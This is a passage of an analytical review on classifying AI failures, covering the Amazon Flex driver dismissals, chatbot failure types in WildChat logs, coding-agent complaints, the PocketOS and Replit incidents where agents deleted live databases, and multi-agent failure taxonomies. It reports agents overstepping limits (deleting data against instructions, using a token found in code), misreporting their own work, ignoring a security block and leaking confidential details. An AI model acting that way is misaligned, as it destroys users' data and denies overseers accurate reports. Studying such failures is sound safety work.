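The human-resources example is *Incident 111* in the AI Incident Database. It concerns Amazon Flex, which delivers parcels using contract drivers. Software rated the drivers, and Amazon dismissed some of them by email with little human involvement. Drivers reported losing their work over things they could not control, such as locked gates and bad weather.

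De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues match the Flex case to the task of analysing employment data and preparing reports. The human-resources workers surveyed wanted a system for this task that explained its decisions and let people challenge them. The Flex system was labelled as fast and as treating its decisions as final. Each of these two traits appeared in seven of the ten incidents involving this task.

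The labels depend on whose account the model read. In The Batch's *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Amazon said that human managers review drivers the software flags and that an algorithm does not make the final decision. Drivers had ten days to appeal, but they and anonymous sources said that appeals rarely succeeded and that the replies seemed automated. The two sides therefore disagree about how much humans actually reviewed the cases, and a language model can hardly settle that from press reports.

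An explanation alone might not have helped the drivers. A driver could receive a clear message that he had lost his work for late deliveries, even though a locked gate had caused the delay. He would have needed a score that allowed for such delays, or a reviewer with the time and authority to overrule it. The trait pair obscures the choice between these fixes because it combines speed, automation and explanation in a single trait, contrasting "fast, automatic decisions without explanation" with decisions that are easy to understand.

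The case also raises the question of whose preferences should count, because the survey recorded those of human-resources staff, while the drivers suffered the harm. A system could do what those staff want and still dismiss people unfairly.

### How much the 84 per cent can prove

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the study includes no tasks that went well. Suppose that 84% of incidents involve a mismatch, and that 80% of uneventful uses of AI at work do too. The odds of an incident would then be only about 1.3 times as high with a mismatch as without one. If only 20% of uneventful uses involved a mismatch, the odds would be 21 times as high. The incident records are equally compatible with both cases, so they cannot show whether removing mismatches would prevent many failures or hardly any.

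The counting rule also makes mismatches easy to find, because an incident counts if a single trait was mismatched in a single task, and the average incident has more than two tasks. With two tasks and 12 trait pairs, the model has 24 chances to report a mismatch. If it wrongly did so 3 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, about half of such incidents would count even if none involved a real mismatch. The model also had to answer every question with yes or no, however little the reports revealed, whereas coders who use the GMF taxonomy can mark a guess as only "potential". According to the study's breakdown, requiring at least two mismatched traits would lower the share of incidents that count from 84 to 68 per cent.

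De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues describe their result as a share of workplace incidents, but they calculated it from only the 214 incidents they could match to a surveyed task. They identified a mismatch in 63 per cent of all 286 workplace incidents. Nobody has checked for a mismatch in the 72 incidents they could not match to a task, though some of these probably involved one too.

Human review provides only limited evidence that the trait labels are accurate. On 100 incidents, the two researchers agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.87) and with the model (0.90), but they were again judging the model's answers rather than coding independently. Both the researchers and the model also knew that each incident had ended badly, which makes it easy to conclude that the system should have been more precise, more insightful or more open to challenge.

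### Whether developers wanted the wrong thing

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attributed a mismatch to developers if the surveyed developers favoured the trait that had caused trouble while workers favoured its opposite. They attributed 293 of the 378 mismatched task occurrences to developers, which is 78 per cent, although their text gives 73.6 per cent. The share was 79 per cent in human resources and 71 per cent in operations, but only 45 per cent in engineering and 44 per cent in customer service.

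None of this shows what the makers of the failed systems wanted. The developers, whom Ranjit and colleagues recruited online, mostly worked in software, data or IT roles. They did not build Legal Genius or the Flex software, and they gave their answers long after some of the systems in the database had failed. A developer who thinks a legal research tool should "bring new ideas" presumably wants new arguments rather than invented precedents. Language models invent citations because their makers have not managed to stop them, and a company that advertises its tool's training on South African law is trying to sell reliability.

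The evidence about Flex suggests that the company, rather than its engineers, was responsible for the failures. A summary of Bloomberg's investigation by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, cites two former employees. An engineer who helped design Flex said Amazon believed the programme's benefits offset the collateral damage. A manager said the company knew the software would make errors, but thought fixing them was needlessly expensive as long as drivers were easy to replace. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues quote the engineer as evidence of a design choice, and elsewhere accept that employers' priorities shape what developers build. If the manager is right, surveying drivers or retraining engineers would have changed little without pressure on Amazon to bear the cost of its mistakes.

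The survey is also too small to identify disagreements on individual tasks. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues treated a difference of more than 0.5 points between the two groups' average ratings as meaningful. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, which is plausible on a five-point scale, two groups of three people drawn from populations with identical views would differ by more than 0.5 points about 54 per cent of the time. Ranjit and colleagues had used the same threshold more cautiously, applying it to averages across whole sectors and combining it with a test of statistical significance.

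Differences of this size are common whether or not anything has failed. Across all 171 tasks, workers and developers differed by an average of 0.8 to 1.4 points on each of the 12 pairs. The engineering result is another reason for caution, because the method attributed 45 per cent of the mismatched occurrences there to developers' preferences even though the surveyed developers and engineers do much the same work.

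Politeness is an even better test of the theory. Ranjit and colleagues used a language model to extend the survey to thousands of tasks, and found that workers and developers differed most over whether AI should be straightforward or polite. If such gaps led to incidents, excessive politeness should be a leading cause, but it accounts for 0.4 per cent of mismatched occurrences. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues reply that the harm from an overly agreeable system may take time to surface and may not be newsworthy. That is a fair point, but it also makes the database a poor place to look for the effects of developers' preferences.

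The existing ratings cover both the 93 tasks that appeared in incidents and the 78 that did not, so they allow a quick check of the theory that developers' preferences cause failures. If the theory is right, the gaps should be wider among the 93. A difference would not prove it, since people may use AI more for some tasks than others, but finding no difference would count heavily against it.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, explain the developers' part differently. They interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models, surveyed 86 more and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from the same database. The developers were generally well aware of how AI could fail, but their practices were weak, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. They also lacked concrete guidelines, good documentation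 and standard tests. This explains invented citations better than a taste for imaginative software does. It also leads to a different intervention, because a developer who already worries about false output needs a way to test for it more than training in what lawyers want.

### Design changes the map supports

The best-supported change is for legal research tools to check their citations. Before showing a decision, a tool could look it up in a database of real judgments, leave it out if it cannot find it, and otherwise link to the text. The lawyer would still have to read the decisions. The case for this change depends only on one failure being concentrated in one task, which is visible without the survey or the theory of traits.

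The map supports giving reasons for decisions about people's jobs and letting someone with authority reverse them. Ten incidents are too few to establish a rule, but a case from engineering supports the same conclusion. In incident 194, an AI system made decisions about field deployments that nobody could override, and the automation team "was unable to turn off the bot" even when it was wrong. An off switch and a working appeal process would limit the harm from a bad decision, whatever its cause.

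Ranjit and colleagues advise making workplace tools plain and concise by default, with a control for users who want more warmth or detail. This is sensible because workers say they prefer it and it may save them time, but these incidents give no reason to expect that it would reduce failures.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also want risk assessments to cover mismatched traits. Before buying a system, an employer could usefully ask the staff who do the task about the 12 pairs. Human-resources staff might say that they must be able to explain a dismissal, and the employer could then refuse any product that gives no reasons. The answers need to be that specific to be useful, because a developer could not work out what to build from "precise rather than basic", the most common mismatch in the study.

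## Failures that users do not report: chatbot logs compared across kinds of use

The workplace study had no uneventful uses of AI to compare with its incidents. Chatbot logs include such uses, and also failures that nobody complained about, which seldom reach an incident database. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) extends a failure map that Potts and Sudhof built from such logs and published a month earlier, in March 2026. The March map covers conversations with GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so its failure rates are historical, but its categories and method are still useful.

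The conversations come from WildChat, a public dataset. Its makers gave anonymous users free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details.

### From a conversation to a failure type

For the March study, a language model read 168,563 conversations and applied whichever of 28 signal tags fitted. A tag records one feature of a conversation, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. The model marked 29,640 conversations (17.6 per cent) as failing to meet the user's goal. The researchers then defined eight failure types as rules that combine tags. Two of them, in words, are:

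- **Confidence trap.** The chatbot gives false information without expressing doubt, and the user accepts it.
- **Death spiral.** The user keeps repeating or correcting a request, and the chatbot keeps giving much the same answer.

Schwartz's legal research for Mata's case looks like a confidence trap.

Anyone who disagrees with a rule can change it and recount the failures without tagging the conversations again. But any mistake in the tags can still affect the count, and the failure rate depends heavily on who does the tagging. In a later revision of the study, three language models apply the tags and one of them then assigns the failure type. On 2,000 exchanges in which the user sent a single message, this procedure found failures in 41.7 per cent of the original answers, more than twice the March rate. The samples differ, but length can hardly explain the gap, because Potts and Sudhof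 found that longer conversations are less likely to succeed. The new procedure is probably stricter. Comparisons between kinds of use are more reliable than either overall rate, because all the conversations being compared were tagged in the same way.

### Failures without a complaint

In the March study, 78 per cent of the failures were invisible, meaning that something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it, such as correcting the chatbot, expressing frustration or repeating a request.

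Much of that figure comes from conversations in which the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the answer. Most conversations were like this. Among longer ones, about 55 per cent of failures were invisible, which is a better guide to how often people let a failure pass when they could have objected. If every failure in a one-message conversation counts as invisible, the two percentages imply that such conversations supplied about half of all failures.

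A user may also notice a failure that the log doesn't show, for example if they close the window and ask a colleague instead. This matters when turning these figures into detectability scores, because a bad answer that the user recognises and discards does much less harm than one the user believes.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can detect dissatisfaction from a user's next message. The study used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and the software had to identify the messages that followed those answers. These made up 17.8 per cent of the total, so random guessing would score 17.8 on the study's measure, which summarises what share of the flagged messages were flagged correctly at different levels of strictness. The best method averaged 33.2, and GPT-5.1 scored at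 most 26.1. Some reactions are easy to miss. One user, who had asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, replied only "SHORTER". The dataset is small and the conversations are old, but a company that searches its logs for complaints should expect to miss many dissatisfied users.

Asking users directly gives better evidence. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes 194 conversations that users rated and annotated with their outcomes. Forty-five had failed, and researchers could understand most of these failures only by reading the user's note alongside the conversation. One user, for example, wrote that the model "made more complicated code than necessary". The seven conversations with factual errors had an average rating of 3.57, compared with 3.02 for all failed conversations and 4.54 for conversations that had not failed. The sample is very small, but the result fits the idea that false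 information bothers people less than other failures do, perhaps because they often don't notice it.

This weakens the March study, because a language model given only the transcript will miss answers that turned out to be useless and will sometimes mark an answer as a failure when the user got what they needed.

### Why complaints can mislead

In their April study, Potts and Sudhof had a language model rate how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot. After they removed two unusual groups of conversations, 20,969 remained, dating from May 2023 to July 2025. At least one failure occurred in 64 per cent of the most skilled users' conversations and in 24 per cent of the least skilled users'. The skilled users attempted harder tasks. Of their failures, 22.1 per cent were invisible, compared with 85.6 per cent for the least skilled users.

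By these figures, a company that counted only conversations whose failures were all visible would find them in about 38 per cent of the most skilled users' conversations and 3 per cent of the least skilled users'. It would conclude that its chatbot failed experts about thirteen times as often as novices. Conversations with only invisible failures show the opposite pattern, at about 14 per cent for the most skilled users and 21 per cent for the least skilled. A priority list based on complaints would therefore favour the most skilled users, who are best able to deal with failures on their own.

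Potts and Sudhof recommend designing products that encourage users to question answers and refine their requests, even if this makes the products less pleasant to use. That may well work, but their evidence is partly circular. The rating model rated users as more skilled if they pushed back and less skilled if they passively accepted answers, so skilled users' failures were bound to be more visible. Controlling for a conversation's length and difficulty doesn't remove this problem. A company could test the advice by encouraging a random half of its users to check answers and comparing how many errors each half caught.

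### Which failures belong to which use

A table of raw counts would mostly show which uses and which failures are common. To find unusual combinations, the researchers used positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), a measure from the study of which words occur together. The standard formulas for a failure type *a* and a kind of use *b* are:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

PPMI(a, b) = max(0, PMI(a, b))

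P(a, b) is the share of failures that are of type *a* and arose in use *b*. P(a) is the share of all failures that are of type *a*, and P(b) is the share that arose in use *b*. If type and use were unrelated, P(a, b) would equal P(a) × P(b), so the ratio of the first to the second would be 1 and its logarithm 0. The formula printed in both the March and April studies omits the logarithm. Without it, taking the larger of zero and the ratio has no effect, because the ratio is never negative.

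Suppose a log contains 1,000 failures, of which 200 occurred in creative writing and 100 were cases of drift, where the chatbot strays from the request. If the two were unrelated, about 20 failures would be drift in creative writing. If there are 40, the ratio of observed to expected failures is 2 and the PPMI is 1. If there are 10, the ratio is 0.5 and the PMI is −1, so the PPMI is set to 0.

Small groups can get high scores by chance. If astrology had five failures and two were drift, the expected number of drift failures would be 0.5, the ratio 4 and the PPMI 2. Astrology would then outrank creative writing because of just two conversations.

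In the WildChat data, visible failures are most over-represented in software development. This is unsurprising, because code that doesn't run is hard to overlook and programmers tend to report the error and ask again. Drift is over-represented in creative writing and design, but in the revised study the silent mismatch, a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, is over-represented there instead. The two types are similar, and annotation of drift was unreliable (kappa of about 0.3). Someone deciding what to fix would do better to combine them into one category, "did not do what the user asked".

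One viral prompt may account for part of this pattern. Potts and Sudhof found that 4,335 conversations in their April sample used variations of this prompt, which asks the chatbot to write image descriptions for Midjourney, an image generator. The descriptions often failed to match what users had specified. All of these conversations took place before October 2024, and they make up about a quarter of the sample up to then, so the March data probably contain many of them too. If the tagging model classed them as creative writing or design, the link between those uses and off-target answers would look stronger than it is for other users. Recalculating the map without these conversations would show how much they affect that link.

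PPMI also does not reveal failures that are common across all kinds of use. In the revised study, the most frequent type is the walkaway, where the user leaves without reaching their goal, but no kind of use has an unusual share of walkaways. A developer needs the counts to judge how much a fix could achieve, and needs PPMI only to decide where to try it first.

### What each failure type suggests fixing

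The researchers name a remedy for the first three types in the table. The other remedies follow from the definitions.

| Failure type | What happens | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The user accepts false information stated with certainty | Calibration, so that the chatbot sounds sure only when it is usually right |
| Drift | Answers stray from the request | A check of each answer against the original request |
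| Death spiral | Corrections have no effect | A redesigned interaction that notices repetition and offers another route |
| Silent mismatch | The chatbot answers a different question | A clarifying question, or a statement of how it understood the request |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses itself without saying so | A check against its earlier statements |
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the goal unmet | A brief question about whether the answer helped |
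| Partial recovery | A correction fixes only part of the problem | A second check of every requirement |
| Mystery failure | The goal is unmet for no clear reason | A person to read the conversation |

The last three types give little indication of what caused the failure. A walkaway could follow a false answer, a misunderstood request or a refusal, so the question to the user helps find out what to fix but is not a remedy. The cause of a confidence trap is fairly clear, but users who believe a false answer cannot report it, so a developer has to check a sample of confident answers against reliable sources.

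### Whether better models would remove these failures

The March study estimated that 94 per cent of the failures would persist in a more capable model. If that is true, developers should put most of their effort into redesigning the interaction rather than waiting for better models. But the estimate is a language model's judgement of what a better model would do, and it was not checked by giving the same requests to a better model.

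In the revised study, the researchers ran that test by giving the 2,000 single-message requests to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with 94 per cent persistence. The result calls for some caution because Opus 4.6 was both one of the models tested and the final judge. The researchers also report that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this was inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

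For Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the new models, the individual tags are more informative than the total because they moved in different directions. Off-topic drift fell from 3.7 per cent of answers to none. Answering without a needed clarification fell from 39.5 per cent but still occurred in 21.7 per cent of answers, and giving more than the user asked for rose from 17.2 to 27.9 per cent. The test could not measure death spirals properly because they take several messages to develop.

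Rerunning old requests on a new model is a reasonable way to forecast failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI with real ChatGPT conversations and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. Forecasts from WildChat conversations were weaker but still informative. The predicted rates can be far off, however. For one form of cheating by GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. The study also tracked misbehaviour such as deception and forbidden content, which is easier to define than an unmet need.

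Later evidence also suggests that well under 94 per cent of failures persist in newer assistants, though many do. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that newer assistants gave a satisfactory answer in 43 per cent of exchanges that had failed real users, according to an automated judge. They repaired 55 per cent of factual errors but only about a third of answers with the wrong length or format. Stronger models repaired more failures of every kind, which is hard to explain if the failures have little to do with capability.

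Some kinds of error change from one model to the next without becoming much rarer. In its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reran conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The new model repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so it probably replaced many old errors with new ones. This test also leaves out confidence traps, because users don't flag errors they believe. Invented software packages have not become much rarer either. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the packages that five newer models mentioned did not exist, compared with 3.6 per cent for the best model of 2024. The five included small, cheap models, so the strongest current models may do better.

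Unstated needs remain a problem even for models released in late 2026. *EverydayBench* (2026) marks down an assistant for each unstated need it fails to look into. GPT-6 Sol lost marks for this 11.8 times per 100 parts of a task, GPT-6.1 Sol 7.3 times and Claude Opus 5.5 4.2 times. The benchmark uses set tasks rather than logs, but its results agree with the rerun of the WildChat requests. A developer can reasonably rely on better models to reduce drift, but clarifying questions still deserve their own design work.

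### Complaints about coding agents

Newer logs exist mainly for programming, where users complain most readily. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions up to April 2026 in which developers worked with AI agents that edit files and run commands. It counts a failure only if the developer objected, and identifies 16,118 failures. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of them, misread what the developer wanted in 27 per cent and misreported its own work in 23 per cent. Some failures belong to more than one group.

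Failures per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, violations of instructions and false reports made up a growing share of failures, while faulty code made up a shrinking share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following instructions or reporting honestly, because tests can check whether code works.

They also measured which failures occur in the same session, using lift, which is PMI without the logarithm. Misreading the developer and doing more than asked had a lift of 1.39, so they occurred together 39 per cent more often than by chance. Faulty code and false reports had a lift of 1.20. Violated instructions and faulty code had a lift of 0.71, which suggests that making agents better programmers will not by itself make them follow instructions.

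Counting only the failures that users complain about distorts these shares. Developers often fix small bugs themselves without mentioning them, so faulty code is probably undercounted. False reports may be undercounted even more, because a developer who trusts an agent's claim that the tests passed has no reason to object.

Logs that include the finished work can reveal some of these silent failures. *SWE-chat* (2026), one of the two datasets that Tang and colleagues used, links each session to the code that the developer saved and records which lines the agent wrote. By September 2026 it held more than 229,000 requests from developers who had agreed to share their sessions. In an earlier analysis of 6,000 sessions, only 44 per cent of the agents' code survived into the saved version. Some of the rest was surely experimental, but the dataset can show that a developer deleted an agent's work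 without comment, which a chatbot log would not.

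## AI agents: locating failures by component and mechanism

When an agent's work is wrong, the developer has to find out which part of the system to repair. An agent combines a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a database, and with software that sends instructions to the model and carries out its commands. Several agents may also work together. An error in one part can pass through others and cause damage several steps later. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. A failure map for agents therefore needs to show where a failure started, how it spread and what finally went wrong.

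### How a routine task erased a company's data

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was a programming tool called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody had attacked it. The failure developed in six steps:

1. During a routine task, the agent ran into a problem with credentials, as The Daily WTF recounts.
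2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) and creating a new one, apparently on the assumption that the volume belonged only to a test copy of the system.
3. It searched the company's code for an access token, which works like a password for software. It found one and used it to send a deletion command to the cloud provider, Railway.
4. Railway deleted the volume at once. Tom's Hardware reports that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but commands sent by software took effect immediately.
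5. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the command erased them too. The most recent backup PocketOS could still recover was three months old.
6. PocketOS suffered a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which disrupted its customers' businesses.

The command was a single request to delete one volume, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reproduces it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software.

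The agent's wrong assumption started the incident, but it would have done little harm if the token had not allowed deletion or if Railway had stored the backups elsewhere. The delay is probably the best fix because it works whatever the reason for the command, including human error. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), would not lead anyone to this fix because its summary gives the cause only as the agent "misinterpreting a routine task".

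Sometimes the first error comes before the agent does anything. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, describes one such case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He wanted a new website to share infrastructure with the course platform, against Claude's advice, Tom's Hardware reports. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop then meant his automation software could not distinguish the live system from duplicates. When the agent tried to clean up the duplicates, it erased the live platform, including years of course data, and the recovery snapshots. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* calls this a chain of "small, reasonable-sounding decisions".

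A map that recorded only the first error would list one of these cases under an agent's bad assumption and the other under a person's setup mistake. But the same safeguard, backups that the agent could not delete, would have limited the harm in both.

### 150 incidents sorted by where they started

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, classify failures by the boundary between components where they begin. They collected 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies that supplied anonymised reports. Each incident had to involve at least two AI components, have a documented root cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to the engineer on call. Two researchers coded which boundary failed, how the failure spread, how it was detected and how long detection took. They then grouped their codes into 23 failure modes in five categories.

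In one incident, a company's scheduled job rebuilt the index of documents its system searched before answering. The job switched to a new method of representing documents as numbers, but the system kept using the old method for users' questions. Searches then returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the language model used them to write fluent, wrong answers for nine days until a user complained. Paul and Nandy classify this as a retrieval failure, which directs the developer to the index. A taxonomy based on visible symptoms would classify it as hallucination, which might lead the developer to look for a better model instead.

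The table shows the five categories. The counts for single failure modes are calculated from the published percentages.

| Where the failure starts | Incidents | Most common failure modes | Closest design pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 (25.3%) | Outdated or mismatched index (16); questions unlike the indexed documents (11) | Quality gate that tests whether retrieved documents are relevant |
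| Generation | 31 (20.7%) | Invention prompted by irrelevant documents (12); wrong output format (8) | Quality gate that compares the answer with the documents |
| Tools | 29 (19.3%) | One slow tool holds up the system (10); a tool's interface changes (8) | Circuit breaker that cuts off a failing component |
| Orchestration | 28 (18.7%) | Endless retries (9); agents starved of resources (8) | Circuit breaker for retries; separate resources for each component |
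| Integration | 24 (16.0%) | Wrong data type (8); mismatched text encoding (7) | Typed interfaces that reject data of the wrong kind |

Typed interfaces are the only pattern that Paul and Nandy tie to a single category. The other matches in the table follow from their examples, and some are approximate. Their fifth pattern, the semantic validator, checks whether an output makes sense and has the right format, so it could help in several categories.

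In 51 per cent of the incidents, the failure was silent, meaning the system kept running and passed its health checks while producing wrong results. Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. An engineer scoring these failures for an FMEA would have good reason to give silent ones a high detectability score, whatever component they came from.

To test the patterns, Paul and Nandy built a system with six components and introduced 23 faults, one for each failure mode. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each pattern. Circuit breakers reduced the average number of components a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Separating resources cut the share of simultaneous requests affected from 78 to 28 per cent. Quality gates caught 73 per cent of silent failures, and semantic validators caught 81 per cent of errors in meaning that had passed format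 checks. Typed interfaces prevented 92 per cent of integration failures.

These percentages have different denominators, so they cannot be used to rank the patterns. If the results carried over to the 150 incidents, typed interfaces would prevent 92 per cent of the 16 per cent that were integration failures, or about 15 per cent of the total. Quality gates would catch 73 per cent of the 51 per cent that were silent, or about 37 per cent of the total. Quality gates therefore look like the better pattern to add first, despite their lower percentage, though they added a typical delay of 120 milliseconds per request.

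The real gains would probably be smaller. Paul and Nandy took the faults from their own taxonomy, and they acknowledge that the comparison system lacked even standard precautions, such as waiting longer between retries. Their coders also reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it is weak evidence of how well two people would agree independently.

One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. It describes a confidence threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs, and so failed a test of exact equality. In the number format that both programming languages normally use, those are the same number. This is a reason to want the underlying reports for the 53 incidents that came from companies, though it does not invalidate the other 149 incidents.

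The PocketOS deletion fits this map poorly. Its closest match is a tool failure mode called permission escalation, which has six incidents, but none of the five patterns clearly addresses it. The command was correctly formatted, and Railway's interface worked as designed. The catalogue is better suited to systems that return wrong answers than to agents that take harmful actions.

### A registry built around what the agent did

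Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, concentrate on actions by AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, court records and security advisories, and merged duplicates among 602 candidates to obtain 487 records. Each record must have a retrievable source and an exact supporting quotation. Other fields cover how the event became public, whether the agent itself acted, how independently it did so, which part of the system was involved, what triggered the event, which safeguards existed and whether anyone was actually harmed. Coders mark a field as unknown if the source does not settle it.

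In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In their record of the incident, Kumar and colleagues code the agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several important commands without approval for each, but was working on a task a user had given it. They code autonomy only from what the agent did and ignore the maker's claims about it.

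The mechanism codes come from a list of ten agent risks by OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance. Each code requires a minimum level of evidence. "Tool misuse" requires evidence that an agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but within its permissions, while "identity and privilege abuse" requires evidence that credentials or authority were misused. The PocketOS deletion could be either, depending on whether a token that the agent found in the code counts as permission to use it. Coders can assign both, since a record can have several codes (the average is 2.14).

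Kumar and colleagues mark thirty-six records as outside the scope of the OWASP list. Most are failures of perception or planning in systems that do not use generative AI. The registry leaves out deepfakes, audits of biased output and systems that only rank people or decide their eligibility, so it cannot support conclusions about discrimination.

The registry is meant to help developers prevent repeated failures by turning past incidents into tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that each start with a hostile instruction hidden in the information an agent reads. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no adversary, such as destructive commands and unrequested publication, and a company that relied on InjecAgent alone would test for none of them. To test for these failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest changing an agent's workload, permissions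 or starting conditions. This is good advice, though they have not shown that developers who use the registry avoid more failures.

A registry can help companies learn from each other's failures only if it records which safeguards worked. After the Replit failure, the company's chief executive said it had introduced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery and a mode in which the agent can only plan, Fortune (2025) reported. Nine months later, PocketOS lost its data through a different agent and a different provider. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how the safeguards performed, and the level of access that the agent's tools had is unknown for every record. Sources also rarely establish whether an action was reversible, although reversibility determined whether the PocketOS data loss was a nuisance or a 30-hour outage.

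The counts are a poor guide to risk. Harm occurred in 54 per cent of the records in which a fully autonomous generative system acted, but in 8 per cent of those involving assistants. Most of the assistant records came from researchers who demonstrated a weakness before it hurt anyone. In the full registry, the rates are nearly equal (45 and 42 per cent) once Kumar and colleagues adjust for how events became public. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The second reviewer could also see the first one's labels, so independent agreement was not measured.

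### What execution traces reveal about teams of agents

Developers can study failures without waiting for a public incident by reading execution traces, the step-by-step records of what each agent received, wrote and did. Mert Cemri and colleagues used traces to build MAST, a 2025 taxonomy that later work on multi-agent systems generally takes as its starting point. They drew 14 failure modes from the traces themselves, and their annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. They then used a language model to help apply the modes to more than 1,600 traces from seven systems.

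The 14 modes form three groups: design failures, such as ignoring the task's instructions; misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or disregarding what another agent reported; and verification failures, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result. Agents in the AppWorld system tended to stop before they had finished, while those in the HyperAgent system tended to repeat steps and approve incorrect work.

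Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents. Defining the agents' roles more clearly raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25 to 34.4 per cent. Making the agents continue until a reviewing agent approved the work raised it to 40.6 per cent. ChatDev already scored 89.6 per cent on HumanEval, an easier test, and the second fix added only about two points there. The fixes helped, but ChatDev still failed most of the harder tasks, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that these failures need more complex solutions.

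Microsoft's red team, which tests the company's AI systems for weaknesses, also published an agent taxonomy in 2025. It separates failures that are new to agents from familiar ones that agents can make worse, and security failures from safety failures. A team can use the taxonomy to check for gaps in its tests, but it doesn't show how often each failure occurs.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) shows which of Cemri and colleagues' failure modes matter most in newer models by comparing failed runs with successful ones, a comparison that incident databases cannot make. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. For every model tested, incorrect verification had the largest gap between failed and successful runs of any mode, which makes it a good candidate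 for a fix. But it also occurred in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs, so counting its occurrences would overstate how often it causes a run to fail.

Failure labels are less certain than the traces. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without an error message, and that language models given the same final answer and the correct answer can disagree about why a run failed. The categories also don't always fit the failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three failures by agents that jointly estimated probabilities. Two matched a group in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint between their views, had no clear match.

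Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared a goal. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or companies and cannot see each other's files, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's. They analysed more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios with models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and defined 20 failure modes in four categories:

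- **Discovery and delegation**, such as never contacting an agent that has a needed document.
- **Grounding**, such as reporting that nobody provided a file when another agent had it all along.
- **Verification**, such as accepting another agent's claim without checking it.
- **Conduct**, such as revealing a client's confidential information.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents noticed a contradiction and did nothing about it. In one case, a security agent marked a software package as blocked, and the release agent shipped it anyway. More careful agents alone would not have prevented that failure, because the warning could not stop the release. They found that checking happened only when the system enforced it, for example with an automatic comparison that rejected mismatched results.

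A good result can hide a failure in how an agent behaved. In a negotiation over a service outage, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the supplier's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential details about the cause of the outage. A company that monitored only whether tasks were completed would have counted this as a success.

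Software did much of the labelling and may have missed some of the checks that agents made, although people reviewed the important labels. The study can show that these failures occur with recent models, but Shekkizhar and colleagues rightly make no claims about how common each one is.

### Three kinds of cause and the logs that reveal them

A trace shows what happened, but an investigator also needs to know why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from the study of human error in aviation and other safety-critical fields. It divides causes into three kinds and lists the evidence that would reveal each. The table applies this scheme to PocketOS.

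| Kind of cause | What it covers | At PocketOS | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | Possibly, no requirement for approval before a deletion | Standing instructions, software logs, records of changes |
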